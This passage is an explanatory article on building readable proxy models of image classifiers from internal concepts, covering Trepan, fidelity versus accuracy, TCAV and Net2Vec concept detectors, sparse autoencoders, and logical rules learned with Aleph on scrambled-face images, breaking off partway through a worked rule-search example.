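# Global interpretable proxy models for deep neural networks

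## What is a global proxy model, and why build it from concepts?

A global proxy model is a small, readable model, such as a decision tree or a set of if-then rules, that reproduces a deep neural network's outputs over the whole range of inputs the network handles. Engineers fit the proxy to the network's outputs. The network stays in use, and people read the proxy to learn how the network's outputs depend on what is in the input. Many papers call the proxy a "surrogate".

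A deep neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes the result to the next layer. In an image classifier, the first list holds the pixel values and the last holds one score per class. The numbers the layers in between produce for an image are its activations. Anyone with a copy of the network can print every weight and activation, but these numbers explain very little. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of safety methods, calls this kind of knowledge sub-symbolic because it is stored in weights and biases, which nobody can read as a line of reasoning.

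Safety engineers state their requirements in words, which can be hard to check against a neural network's outputs. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, a doctoral thesis on camera-based perception in cars, gives the example "eyes usually belong to an obstacle". A pedestrian detector has an output for pedestrians but none for eyes, so an engineer can't check this requirement from its outputs. One of the thesis's remedies is to build a global proxy whose inputs are concepts such as eyes.

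### Local explanations and models readable by design

Most well-known explanation methods are local, meaning their explanations hold only near one input. LIME, a method from 2016, divides an image into patches of similar pixels, hides various combinations of them, and records how the network's score changes. It then fits a linear model to the results, which gives each patch a weight. Other images have different patches, so the weights do not carry over. Someone who wants to know how a network treats pedestrians in general would have to look through many of these explanations and generalise by eye. A global proxy makes the generalisation explicit, so other people can test it.

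Heatmaps, which colour the pixels that mattered most to a decision, are also limited in what they can express. Houben and colleagues give the example of a network that labels a person as asleep because the eyes are closed. A heatmap can mark the eyes, but it cannot express "closed". Rules can express properties, relations and combinations of them.

The other alternative is a network that is readable by design. In a concept bottleneck model, engineers train one layer so that each of its units stands for a named concept, and the network computes its final answer from those units alone. There is no need to check whether the explanation agrees with the model, because the readable layer is part of the model. However, the developers must choose the concepts in advance, label training data for them, and accept any loss in performance that the constraint causes. A proxy is built afterwards and leaves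 the network unchanged, which suits an assessor who receives a finished product. The two approaches can also be combined. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of more than thirty methods, describes work from 2021 in which a concept bottleneck model learned to imitate an existing classifier and so served as its proxy.

### Why the inputs must be concepts

A decision tree is readable only if its inputs mean something. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, is a list of 150,528 numbers. Suppose a tree reproduced a classifier perfectly, and one of its branches assigned the class "car" whenever the red value of pixel 31,407 exceeded 140 and the blue value of pixel 40,212 was below 65. A reader could easily follow this rule but would learn nothing about cars from it. The rule would probably also fail if the camera moved slightly to the left, because the same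 car would then cover different pixels. Houben and colleagues point out that linear models and rule sets also need interpretable inputs to be interpretable. They consider this a serious obstacle to using proxies, because neither the pixels nor the network's few output classes usually provide such inputs.

A concept is a property or part that people can name or recognise. For images, Schwalbe's review includes whole objects ("person"), parts ("head", "leg"), materials ("wooden"), textures ("striped"), colours, and properties of the whole scene ("rainy"). Most concepts that are useful for a proxy are ones the network never outputs, such as body parts in a pedestrian detector. If the network's activations contain information about legs, a small additional model can extract it, and a rule can then use "leg" as an input.

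There is some evidence that coarser, more meaningful inputs also help a small model to match a large one. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) explained the same classifiers with rules over thousands of fine-grained features, such as single words, and with rules over groups of related features. With trees between one and five levels deep, the grouped rules agreed with the classifier more often on most of the data sets, though on three of them the fine-grained rules did better at some depths. None of the data consisted of images, so the result is only suggestive for vision, but the likely reason would apply there too. A tree with few splits can use only a few inputs, so each one needs to carry a lot of information.

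### The three parts of a concept-based proxy

The lower layers of the network, g, turn an image x into activations g(x), and the upper layers, h, turn those activations into a class, so the network computes h(g(x)). A concept-based proxy keeps g but replaces h with a set of concept detectors, c, and a readable model, r. Each detector is a small model, usually no more complicated than a weighted sum, that takes the activations and returns a value for one concept, such as whether a wheel is present. The readable model then turns these values into a class. The full proxy computes r(c(g(x))), which should equal h(g(x)) on as many images as possible.

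To fit r, an engineer runs a large set of images through the network and builds a table with one row per image and one column per concept, holding the detectors' values. The last column holds the network's answer, even when that answer is wrong. Any standard method for learning trees, rules or linear models can then fit r to the table. People may have labelled examples of wheels and windows to train the detectors, but the last column uses no human labels.

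Only r is readable. The proxy still needs the network's lower layers, which are as hard to read as before. The detectors are simple in form, but their weights refer to unnamed activations. A reader can therefore follow the rule "wheel and window and no wing, so car" without knowing what makes the wheel detector fire. If it fires on any dark circle, the reader will still take it to mean "wheel" and draw the wrong conclusion about the network. This kind of proxy moves the opaque part of the explanation into the detectors, where engineers can at least test it one concept at a time.

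The split between g and h does not always fall at a single layer. In a 2020 method, Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid chose, for each concept, the layer that gave the best detector, so one proxy may use concepts from several layers.

### From Trepan to concept inputs

Fitting readable rules to a neural network is a much older idea than deep learning. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) traces it to the end of the 1980s, when Stephen Gallant extracted logical rules from a simple network to explain the conclusions of an expert system. Two families of methods followed. Decompositional methods derive rules for each unit of the network and then combine them. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a closed box and learn rules that map its inputs to its outputs. A concept-based proxy combines elements of both, because it takes its inputs from inside the network but learns its rules from the network's outputs.

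Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced the pedagogical method that most resembles a modern proxy. Their algorithm, Trepan, grows a decision tree using the network as an oracle, which means that the network labels every example. Decision trees normally run short of data as they grow, because each branch holds fewer training examples than the one above it. Trepan avoids this by generating new examples for the network to label. It estimates from the training data how often each feature takes each value, then uses those estimates to draw random values that satisfy the conditions on the path to the current node. In the experiments, Trepan used at least 1,000 examples, counting both real and generated ones, to choose each split.

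Trepan also decides where to grow next by looking at disagreement with the network. It scores each node n as

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach is the estimated share of all examples that arrive at the node and fidelity is the share of those on which tree and network agree. The highest score marks the place where a further split could gain the most agreement. A split may test one feature or take the form "at least m of these n conditions hold", which packs several ordinary splits into one. Craven and Shavlik capped the trees at 15 internal nodes to keep them legible.

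They tried the method on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising two kinds of DNA region (promoters and protein-coding regions), and classifying congressional voting records. For comparison, they trained ordinary trees directly on the data with C4.5, a standard tree learner. All figures except the number of features are percentages on test examples.

| Task | Input features | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Trepan fidelity |
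|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| Promoters | 57 | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein coding | 64 | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Voting | 15 | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

Trepan's trees agreed with the networks on roughly 86 to 96 percent of examples and were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every task, although the difference was not statistically significant on the promoters task. The networks were tiny, with one hidden layer of at most 40 units and at most 64 input features, each meaningful on its own.

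In 1995, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed a common scheme for judging extracted rules. *The Truth Will Come to Light* (Tickle et al., 1998) extended the scheme to more kinds of network, and later surveys often credit that paper with the four criteria. Accuracy is the share of unseen examples that the rules classify correctly. Fidelity is the share on which the rules agree with the network. Consistency means that rules from different training sessions classify the same examples in the same way. Comprehensibility is measured by size, usually the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) instead measured a tree's comprehensibility by the average number of decision nodes an example passes through to reach an answer.

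The last criterion, comprehensibility, is the weakest. Craven and Shavlik admitted that it is hard to measure and counted nodes and symbols instead. That count ignores whether people can understand the inputs, so the two-condition pixel rule about cars would score very well. The omission did little harm while the inputs were things like a patient's age or a politician's vote, and it persisted for a long time. The tree-extraction method in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) was clearly more faithful than ordinary tree learning, but one of its showcase problems, balancing a simulated pole on a cart, had just four input numbers.

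Trepan would run on an image classifier, but the result would not be useful. Its splits would name single pixels, and the examples it generates would be noise, because it draws each feature separately, whereas neighbouring pixels in a real photograph are far from independent. In a separate line of work, several groups showed in 2017 and 2018 how to locate human concepts in the activations of image networks, and the outputs of their detectors could replace Trepan's named features. Schwalbe's review lists the first proxies of this type: an additive model over concept scores by Chen and colleagues in 2019, then in 2020 logical rules by Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid, and decision trees and linear models in a method called CME by Kazhdan and colleagues.

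### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity and accuracy are easy to confuse, because both are percentages of matching answers. They differ in what the answers have to match. For a proxy p, a network f and n test images with true labels y:

fidelity = (number of images with p(x) = f(x)) / n

accuracy = (number of images with p(x) = y) / n

Suppose a network reports whether a person is present in each of ten street images. It misses a half-hidden pedestrian in image 5 and reports a person in image 10, which shows a shop mannequin. There are two candidate proxies for this network.

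| Images | Truth | Network | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | person | person | person | person |
| 3 | person | person | no person | person |
| 5 | person | no person | no person | person |
| 6 to 9 | no person | no person | no person | no person |
| 10 | no person | person | person | no person |

The network is right on eight images out of ten. Proxy A agrees with it on nine, so its fidelity is 90 percent, but it is right on only seven. Proxy B is right on all ten and agrees with the network on eight. B is the better pedestrian detector, but an inspector should prefer A because A's rules reproduce both of the network's mistakes. A reader of those rules has some chance of finding out how the missed pedestrian and the mannequin are related, while B's rules give no hint that the mistakes exist. *NN2Rules* (2022), a method for turning networks into rule lists, singles out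 agreement on the network's errors because people often want an explanation so they can debug the network.

Zhou argued that no algorithm can avoid this conflict. If a two-class test set gains one example that the network gets wrong, the rules must match either the network or the true label, so either fidelity or accuracy rises and the other falls. Zhou concluded that researchers had been mixing two goals. Someone who wants an accurate, readable classifier, and uses the network only to get one, should ignore fidelity. Someone who wants to understand the network should ignore accuracy, and should even regard rules that outperform the network as a bad sign. Inspecting or certifying a network requires understanding it, so a proxy built for either purpose should be judged on fidelity.

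Craven and Shavlik's promoter task shows, on real data, that a tree can come close to a network's accuracy without closely matching its predictions. The tree classified 87.6 percent of the test examples correctly, compared with 90.6 percent for the network, but the two agreed on only 85.7 percent of the examples.

Agreement also measures only whether the proxy and the original model give the same answers. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes this "external" fidelity from "internal" fidelity, which requires the proxy to reach its answers in the same way as the original model and is much harder to assess.

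## How are concepts read from a network's internal activations?

In a concept-based proxy, r(c(g(x))), the readable model r receives only the outputs of the concept detectors c. Engineers can obtain these detectors in two ways. In the supervised approach, people choose a concept, collect examples of it and train a small model to recognise it in the activations. In the unsupervised approach, an algorithm searches the activations for recurring patterns, and people try to name the patterns afterwards.

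### From labelled examples to a concept vector

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known supervised method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). An analyst interested in the concept "striped" gathers some images of striped things and some random images. The sets can be small and need not come from the network's training data. One test in the paper used 30 images per concept from a search engine. The analyst runs both sets through the network, records the activations in one chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart.

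A linear classifier multiplies each of the m activations by a weight, then adds up the results together with a constant, the bias b:

score(a) = w · a + b = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₘaₘ + b

A positive score means "concept present". The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts the score to a value between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the dividing line. The points where the score is zero form a flat boundary between the two sets. The weight vector w is normal (perpendicular) to this boundary and points towards the concept's examples. Kim and colleagues use this direction as the concept vector.

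Suppose a layer has only two units. Unit 1 responds to wheels and also to bright light, while unit 2 responds to bright light alone. Four images give these activations:

| Image | Wheel? | a₁ | a₂ | Score, a₁ − a₂ − 1 | σ(score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | yes | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 3 | no | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 4 | no | 3 | 3 | −1 | 0.27 |

Unit 1 alone can't detect wheels, because its value is 3 for both image 1, which has a wheel, and image 4, which doesn't. TCAV normally uses a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Here, the SVM gives w = (1, −1) and b = −1. The detector subtracts the effect of the light and classifies all four images correctly.

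Any set of images produces a vector of this kind, even a set with nothing in common, so the analyst has to check what the classifier has learned. The analyst can measure its accuracy on images it was not trained on, or sort new images by how closely their activations line up with the vector. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes using a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the CEO photographs showed people in suits.

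A good detector shows that a layer contains information about a concept, but the later layers might ignore that information. TCAV therefore also measures how the score for a class changes when the activations move a little in the direction of the concept. If h_k(a) is the score that the later layers compute for class k, and v is the concept vector, then the sensitivity for one image is

S(a) = ∇h_k(a) · v

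where ∇h_k lists how fast the class score rises with each activation. The TCAV score is the share of images of class k for which S is positive. To rule out accidents, Kim and colleagues repeat the whole procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images, and accept a concept only if the average score differs significantly from 0.5. This test removed a spurious result that had linked "dotted" to zebras.

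The TCAV paper also tests the method on four networks whose reliance on captions could be measured independently. The networks were trained on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the images, and in some training sets many of the captions were wrong. Testing each network on pictures without captions showed how much it relied on the text, and the TCAV scores closely followed these results. The experiment is small, but it is good evidence that a concept vector can identify something the network uses.

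### From a yes or no to a mask

TCAV gives one answer per image, but a rule such as "the eyes are above the mouth" also depends on where each part is. These positions can be recovered from convolutional networks, the usual type for images. A convolutional layer applies a set of filters, each a small pattern detector, at every position of a coarse grid laid over the image, so the activations at one grid position describe one region of the image.

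Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, learn one weight per filter and use the same weights at every position. Their formula for the concept mask M of an image x is

M(x) = σ( Σₖ wₖ · 1[Aₖ(x) > Tₖ] )

Here Aₖ(x) is the grid of activations from filter k, and Tₖ is a threshold that only the strongest 0.5 percent of that filter's activations exceed. The bracket equals 1 where the activation exceeds the threshold and 0 elsewhere. The method enlarges the mask to the size of the image and counts every pixel above 0.5 as part of the concept. Later versions often drop the thresholds and compute σ(w · a + b) directly from the activations a at each position. If the four rows of the table above came from four positions in one image, the detector would mark only the first two as wheel.

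Sharing the weights also makes the detector much smaller. A layer with 14 by 14 positions and 512 filters has 100,352 activations. The original TCAV uses a weight for each activation, whereas Net2Vec uses 512 weights, one per filter.

Fong and Vedaldi score a mask by its intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the mask and the hand-labelled region overlap, divided by the total area they cover. If the mask has 60 pixels, the labelled region has 80, and they share 40, the IoU is 40 / (60 + 80 − 40) = 0.40. They sum the intersections and unions separately over all test images before dividing.

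They used the method to test whether one filter is enough to represent a concept, as some earlier work had assumed. On AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, they trained masks for 682 concepts and compared each with the best single filter. The combination of filters did at least as well for 75.7 percent of the concepts in the last convolutional layer and 91.6 percent in the first. Many filters also responded to several concepts, including one that responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. Labelling each filter with its best-matching concept would therefore give a proxy poorer and more ambiguous inputs.

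The combinations did worse than single filters mainly on concepts with few examples or on very small objects, which covered less than 1 percent of the image on average. This is a drawback for safety work, where small parts of distant people can matter a great deal.

### Which layer to use

Early layers mostly respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into objects. Kim and colleagues found that detectors for colours were accurate throughout the network, while those for objects and people improved in higher layers. But later layers often have coarser grids, so they can recognise objects better while locating them less precisely. Fong and Vedaldi saw this in the image classifier GoogLeNet. Its final layer, with a 7 by 7 grid, produced worse masks than the last convolutional layer of another network, which had a 14 by 14 grid. An earlier GoogLeNet layer with a 14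 by 14 grid produced better masks than the other network's layer.

There is no general rule for finding the best layer in advance. For each concept, an engineer can pick the layer with the best detector, as Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid did. The layer still has to suit the proxy's purpose. If a concept only becomes readable near the output, a proxy that uses it can describe at most the last few steps of the computation.

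### Body parts in an object detector

The original Net2Vec settings barely worked for parts of objects. Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, confirmed that the average IoU for parts was below 0.05 and pointed out that a detector could reach this level by marking every pixel as the concept. For example, if legs take up 4 percent of all pixels, a mask that covers everything scores 0.04.

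Schwalbe replaced the training procedure. The new loss function, the Dice loss, compares the predicted mask M′ with the labelled mask M:

loss = 1 − 2 ΣMM′ / (ΣM + ΣM′)

The sums run over all pixels. A detector can't lower this loss much by labelling the large background correctly, because only pixels where both masks are positive add to the numerator. Schwalbe also used a different optimiser, smaller batches and a higher learning rate, and dropped the activation thresholds after finding that they made no noticeable difference.

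With these settings, Schwalbe trained detectors for legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes in the classifier AlexNet, the larger classifier VGG16, and Mask R-CNN, which detects people and other objects in a scene. Overlap was far higher than the old level of 0.05. Mask R-CNN did significantly better than the two classifiers, in which hands and feet remained difficult to detect. Later layers generally gave the best results despite their low resolution. The detectors' vectors were also similar for related body parts, with hand close to arm and foot close to leg, while eye was the most different from the rest.

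Overlap scores (IoU) for small parts tend to be modest even when a detector is useful, partly because the detector marks whole grid cells. Suppose an eye covers 8 by 8 pixels and the detector correctly marks the one cell that contains it, which covers 16 by 16 pixels. The overlap is 64 pixels and the union is 256, so the IoU is 0.25. The labels also lower the scores, because Schwalbe generated them by drawing lines and dots on marked body joints and used the wrist for the hand. A detector that outlined a hand perfectly would therefore still score below 1.

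A proxy may not need an accurate outline of a concept. If a rule depends only on whether an eye is present, a mask with an IoU of 0.25 could be adequate. A rule about the arrangement of parts, such as the face rules that Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid learned in 2020, is more sensitive to errors in position. In either case, an engineer should also measure how often the detector gives the rule the correct input value, because IoU doesn't measure this directly.

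A pooled score can also overstate how well a detector works. Suppose one image has a nearby leg of 900 pixels and nine others have distant legs of 20 pixels each. A detector that outlines the nearby leg perfectly and misses the rest scores 900 / 1,080, or 0.83, although it fails on nine of the ten images. Fong and Vedaldi found a milder form of this problem with single filters, which had zero overlap on many individual images.

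Detector errors compound when a rule combines several concepts. If a rule needs three concepts, each detector is right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, all three inputs are correct in only about 73 percent of cases. A learner that fits the proxy to these noisy inputs may partly compensate by choosing rules that work despite the errors. That can raise fidelity, but the concept names in the rules may then not mean quite what a reader expects.

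### Why repeated training gives different vectors

When a layer has 100,352 activations and the analyst has 60 images, a huge number of boundaries perfectly separate the concept images from the random counterexamples. The boundary that training finds depends on which random images are used, and it can also depend on the training procedure. According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), the original TCAV code fits its SVM by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps and often visits the examples in random order.

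Schwalbe's remedy is to train several detectors for the same concept, normalise each weight vector by dividing it by its length, and average the results. Without normalisation, the vector with the largest weights would dominate. Suppose one run gives w = (1, −1) and b = −1, and another gives w = (10, 0) and b = −30. The plain average of the weights, (5.5, −0.5), points almost the same way as the second vector. Normalising first gives (0.71, −0.71) and (1, 0), and their average, (0.85, −0.35), lies midway between the two directions. Dividing each detector's bias by the length of its original weight vector leaves its boundary unchanged, and the average of the resulting biases is −1.85. The combined detector still classifies all four images in the table correctly.

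Averaging helps if the runs scatter around one correct direction, but it can't correct an error they all share. *Navigating Neural Space* (2025) identifies such an error. A classifier trained to separate two sets uses any activation that helps, including activations that are unrelated to the concept but help cancel out a distracting signal. This is why the wheel detector has a negative weight on unit 2. Wheels don't affect unit 2, but a reader could conclude from the concept vector (1, −1) that adding a wheel lowers that unit's activation.

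An alternative is to subtract the average activations of the images without the concept from those of the images with it. In the table, the averages are (4, 2) with a wheel and (2, 2) without, so the difference is (2, 0), which correctly shows that wheels affect only unit 1. This vector is better than the SVM's for predicting the effect of an extra wheel in the input, but worse for detecting wheels, because it uses only unit 1 and so can't separate image 1 from image 4. A proxy's rules need correct values for each image, so the SVM's vector is the better choice for a proxy here.

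Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, tested how much this choice affects the stability of TCAV scores. They compared the SVM with SignalCAV, a method from *Navigating Neural Space* that amounts to taking the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. They used four networks and five data sets, and usually trained 30 vectors per concept. Scores varied less between runs with SignalCAV in 11 of 13 combinations of network and data set. In one test on a classifier for blond hair, they measured how the concept "necktie" affected the class "not blond". In a late layer of the network DenseNet-121, the SVM gave an inconclusive average score of 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.34, while SignalCAV gave 1.00 in every run.

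Aslam and colleagues also proved that the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1 in the penultimate layer of many networks. The class score there is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, h_k(a) = u · a + constant, so the sensitivity S = u · v is the same for every image. The TCAV score is then 1 if u · v is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the class weights in the wheel example are u = (1, 2). With the SVM's vector, u · v = 1 − 2 = −1, so the score is 0 and wheels seem to count against the class in every image. With the difference of averages, for the same network and the same four images, u · v = 2, so the score is 1 and wheels seem to count in favor of the class.

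*α-TCAV* (2026) attributes much of the instability to this hard cut between 0 and 1. When u · v is close to zero, a tiny change in the concept vector can switch the score from one extreme to the other. Collecting more examples may not remove the resulting variance.

Concept scores can also disagree between layers. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports a case in which the concept "cross" appeared to favour a class in one layer and to count against it in the next. The paper speculates that vectors from different layers capture different components of the same concept. Aslam and colleagues found better agreement near the output. They compared each layer's scores with those from the penultimate layer, using 1 minus the average absolute difference, so that 1 means perfect agreement. With SignalCAV, most values for the four or so layers before the penultimate one were above 0.75.

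Aslam and colleagues' results were much weaker on ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs in a thousand classes. In the network ResNet-50, agreement with SignalCAV fell from 1.00 in the nearest layer to 0.24 in the fifth layer back. The SVM's agreement fell less, from 0.95 to 0.44, and they recommend it for such cases. SignalCAV therefore loses its advantage on the most realistic of the image data sets.

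All of these comparisons concern TCAV scores, but a proxy uses the detectors' outputs. Two vectors that point in rather different directions may still give the same output for nearly every image. A more relevant test would be to retrain the detectors several times and measure how often their outputs change and whether the proxy's rules change too. Even a detector that gives stable outputs could be wrong, for example by mistaking suits for CEOs in every run.

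A single vector may also be too simple to represent a concept. In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) computed a separate vector for each image and looked at how the vectors were distributed. A network may represent sub-concepts such as nearby and distant cars differently, and its representations of cars, buses and trucks may overlap. Mikriukov et al. found that with training sets of only 50 to 100 images, a single vector already averages out the smaller sub-concepts. Averaging several detectors would hide these differences even more.

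These results complicate Schwalbe's earlier finding that the three networks represented body parts in mostly the same way at different sizes. In that study's best layers, a detector trained on people of one size had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the detector trained on all sizes (1 would mean identical directions). The detectors for distant people deviated most. A similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so the networks could still represent distant pedestrians partly separately.

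### Finding concepts without labels

Unsupervised methods find concepts in the activations without labelled examples. ACE, which Ghorbani and colleagues proposed in 2019, first cuts images into patches of similar pixels, as LIME does. According to Schwalbe, it then clusters patches with similar activations and treats each cluster as a concept, with the cluster's centre as the concept vector. A person looking at the patches in a cluster may recognise them as, say, wheels. Clustering usually assigns each patch to only one group, which is a limitation when a patch is both striped and furry.

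Matrix factorisation allows such mixtures. Mikriukov and colleagues place two well-known methods in this family: ICE (invertible concept-based explanations), from 2021, and CRAFT (concept recursive activation factorization for explainability), from 2023. Both collect activations in a table A, with one row per image region and one column per filter, and approximate it as a product of two smaller tables:

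A ≈ U V

Each row of V is a concept vector, and each row of U lists how much of each concept a region contains. Both methods use non-negative matrix factorisation, in which no entry in U or V can be negative. Concepts can then only add to each other, which tends to produce recognisable parts. For example, with three filters and the concept vectors (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1), a region with activations (4, 3, 3) contains two units of the first concept and one of the second, because 2 × (2, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 3, 1) = (4, 3, 3). A proxy can use the amounts in U directly as inputs. ICE factorises the activations at individual grid positions, while CRAFT works with crops of the image and can break a concept down further by repeating the process in an earlier layer.

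The analyst must choose the number of concepts. With too few, unrelated patterns end up in one concept, and with too many, one pattern splits into several concepts that a reader would struggle to tell apart.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a much larger set of concepts, often many times the number of activations in the layer. It converts the activations a into a long list of features f and then tries to reconstruct a from them:

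f = ReLU(W₁a + b₁)

â = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ. The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises active features so that only a few are active for any one input. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each column of W₂ acts as a concept vector, and the matching entry of f shows how strongly that feature is present.

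*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) traces the method to decades of work on sparse coding and reports that by mid-2024 researchers had used it on models with billions of parameters. In language models, the features can also serve as parts of a replacement model. The survey lists several failures: some features never become active, some duplicate each other, and training from a different random starting point can produce different features. The last problem matters most for a proxy, because a rule that relies on a feature from one run may have no counterpart in the next.

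### People's concepts and the network's concepts

A proxy for checking safety requirements needs detectors for the concepts those requirements name, such as "eye". Supervised methods provide these detectors, and the labelled images can be used to test them. But the network may rely on something nobody labelled. *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) warns that any fixed vocabulary can bias an explanation and miss important parts of the computation, and that labelling is costly and subjective. For example, if a network recognises cars by their number plates but the engineer supplies only wheels and windows as concepts, the proxy will explain cars by their wheels and windows. It may still match the network well, because all three usually appear together.

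Unsupervised methods can find the number plates because they start from patterns that occur in the activations. But people may not be able to name these patterns. A cluster of dark round patches might be wheels or headlights, so any name for it is a guess. A common pattern may also have no influence on the output. An inspector with a list of requirements would more naturally start with supervised concepts, then use unsupervised ones to check for anything the list has left out.

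In 2020, Yeh and colleagues proposed a measure of how much a set of concepts leaves out, which they call completeness. It asks how accurately the network's later layers can still classify images if they receive only the information in the concept scores. For a set of concepts C, the formula is

completeness(C) = (A_C − A_random) / (A_network − A_random)

A_network is the original network's accuracy on labelled test images, and A_random is the accuracy of random guessing. A_C is the highest accuracy that the network's later layers can achieve when an additional model converts the concept scores back into activations for them to classify. In practice, researchers train one such model and use the resulting accuracy as an estimate of A_C.

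Suppose a network with ten equally common classes classifies 90 percent of test images correctly, and 74 percent when it can use only the concept scores. Random guessing would be correct on 10 percent. Completeness is then (0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.80, so the concepts retain 80 percent of the network's advantage over guessing.

High completeness doesn't guarantee a good proxy. The additional model may combine the concept scores in ways too complicated for a small decision tree to reproduce. Completeness also measures accuracy on the true labels rather than fidelity to the network, so a set of concepts can have a completeness of 1 even if the version of the network restricted to them makes different mistakes from the original.

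## How can logical rules reproduce an image classifier's decisions?

A proxy also needs a readable model that turns the concept detectors' outputs into a class. Logical rules are one option, and they suit decisions that depend on how an object's parts are arranged. In *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2020) learned such rules for three networks that distinguish normal faces from scrambled ones.

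### Normal and scrambled faces

Rabold and colleagues generated the images, a data set they named Picasso, from photographs of faces. They covered the eyes, nose and mouth with a skin-like texture and pasted in parts cut from photographs in the same collection. The parts are in their usual places in half of the images and swapped in the rest, so there might be a nose where an eye should be. Every image contains two eyes, a nose and a mouth, so the two classes differ only in how these parts are arranged.

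The three networks were AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNeXt-50. All had already learned to classify everyday photographs, and Rabold and colleagues retrained their later layers on 18,002 Picasso images. Each retrained network gives an image a confidence between 0 and 1, and a value above 0.5 means "face". On 1,998 further images, half of them normal faces, every network was more than 99 percent accurate.

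### From masks to facts

For each network, Rabold and colleagues trained detectors that mark the eyes, nose and mouth with masks. They used about 450 labelled images per concept, picked the layer that gave the best masks for that concept, and averaged 15 detectors. The masks were rough, with overlap scores (IoU) above 0.22 for all the chosen detectors and reaching 0.35 for eyes in VGG16. The best layers were fairly early ones, so the rules stand in for a large part of each network's computation.

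A rule learner needs facts, which are short statements about named objects, so it can't use masks directly. A small program produces these facts in three steps.

The program first gives each part a position. Masks often contain stray pixels away from the part, so the program keeps only the largest connected patch, or the two largest for eyes, and takes the midpoint between each patch's outer edges. If the nose patch runs from column 90 to column 130 and from row 100 to row 140, the nose is at (110, 120).

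The program then compares the positions of every pair of parts. Part A is above part B, written top_of(A, B), if A is higher in the image and the horizontal distance between them is at most twice the vertical distance. The relation left_of works the same way with the two directions exchanged. Suppose an eye is at (30, 30) and the nose is at (50, 50), with rows counted from the top. Both distances are 20, so the eye is above and to the left of the nose. The program doesn't record "right of" or "below", because they would repeat the same facts with the parts swapped.

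Finally, it writes everything down in the notation of Prolog, a programming language for logic:

```
contains(image1, p1).   isa(p1, nose).
contains(image1, p2).   isa(p2, mouth).
top_of(p1, p2).
```

The rule learner treats any fact missing from the list as false. If a detector misses a mouth, the learner treats the image as having no mouth.

### How Aleph finds a rule

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is the field of machine learning that learns logical rules from examples and facts. An ILP system receives positive examples E⁺, negative examples E⁻ and background facts B. It searches for a set of rules H that meets two conditions:

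B ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in E⁺

B ∪ H ⊭ e for every e in E⁻

The sign ⊨ means "logically implies". Together, the facts and rules should imply that each positive example belongs to the class, but not that any negative example does. For a proxy, the positive examples are the images the network classifies as faces, and the negative examples are the ones it rejects.

Rabold and colleagues used an ILP system called Aleph. A toy example with three images shows how it works. Each part in an image occupies one of four places. Parts in the top row count as above those in the centre and at the bottom, and the part in the centre counts as above the one at the bottom. The example omits the left_of relation for brevity.

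| Image | Network's answer | Top left | Top right | Centre | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | face | eye | eye | nose | mouth |
| 2 | no face | nose | eye | eye | mouth |
| 3 | no face | mouth | eye | nose | eye |

Aleph repeats four steps:

1. It picks a positive example that no rule covers yet. Here this can only be image 1.
2. It writes the most specific rule that covers the example, using every fact about the image but replacing the names of the parts with variables. For image 1 this rule has 13 conditions: four for the parts the image contains, four for their types, and five for which part is above which.
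3. It searches for a more general rule that uses only some of these conditions and still excludes the negative examples.
4. It adds the rule to its results and crosses off every positive example that the rule covers. If any are left, it returns to step 1.

Most of the work is in step 3. These are some of the candidates for the toy images:

| Conditions | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
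| There is a nose and a mouth | covered | covered | covered |
| … and the nose is above the mouth | covered | covered | not covered |
| … and something is above the nose | covered | not covered | covered |
| … and both of these hold | covered | not covered | not covered |

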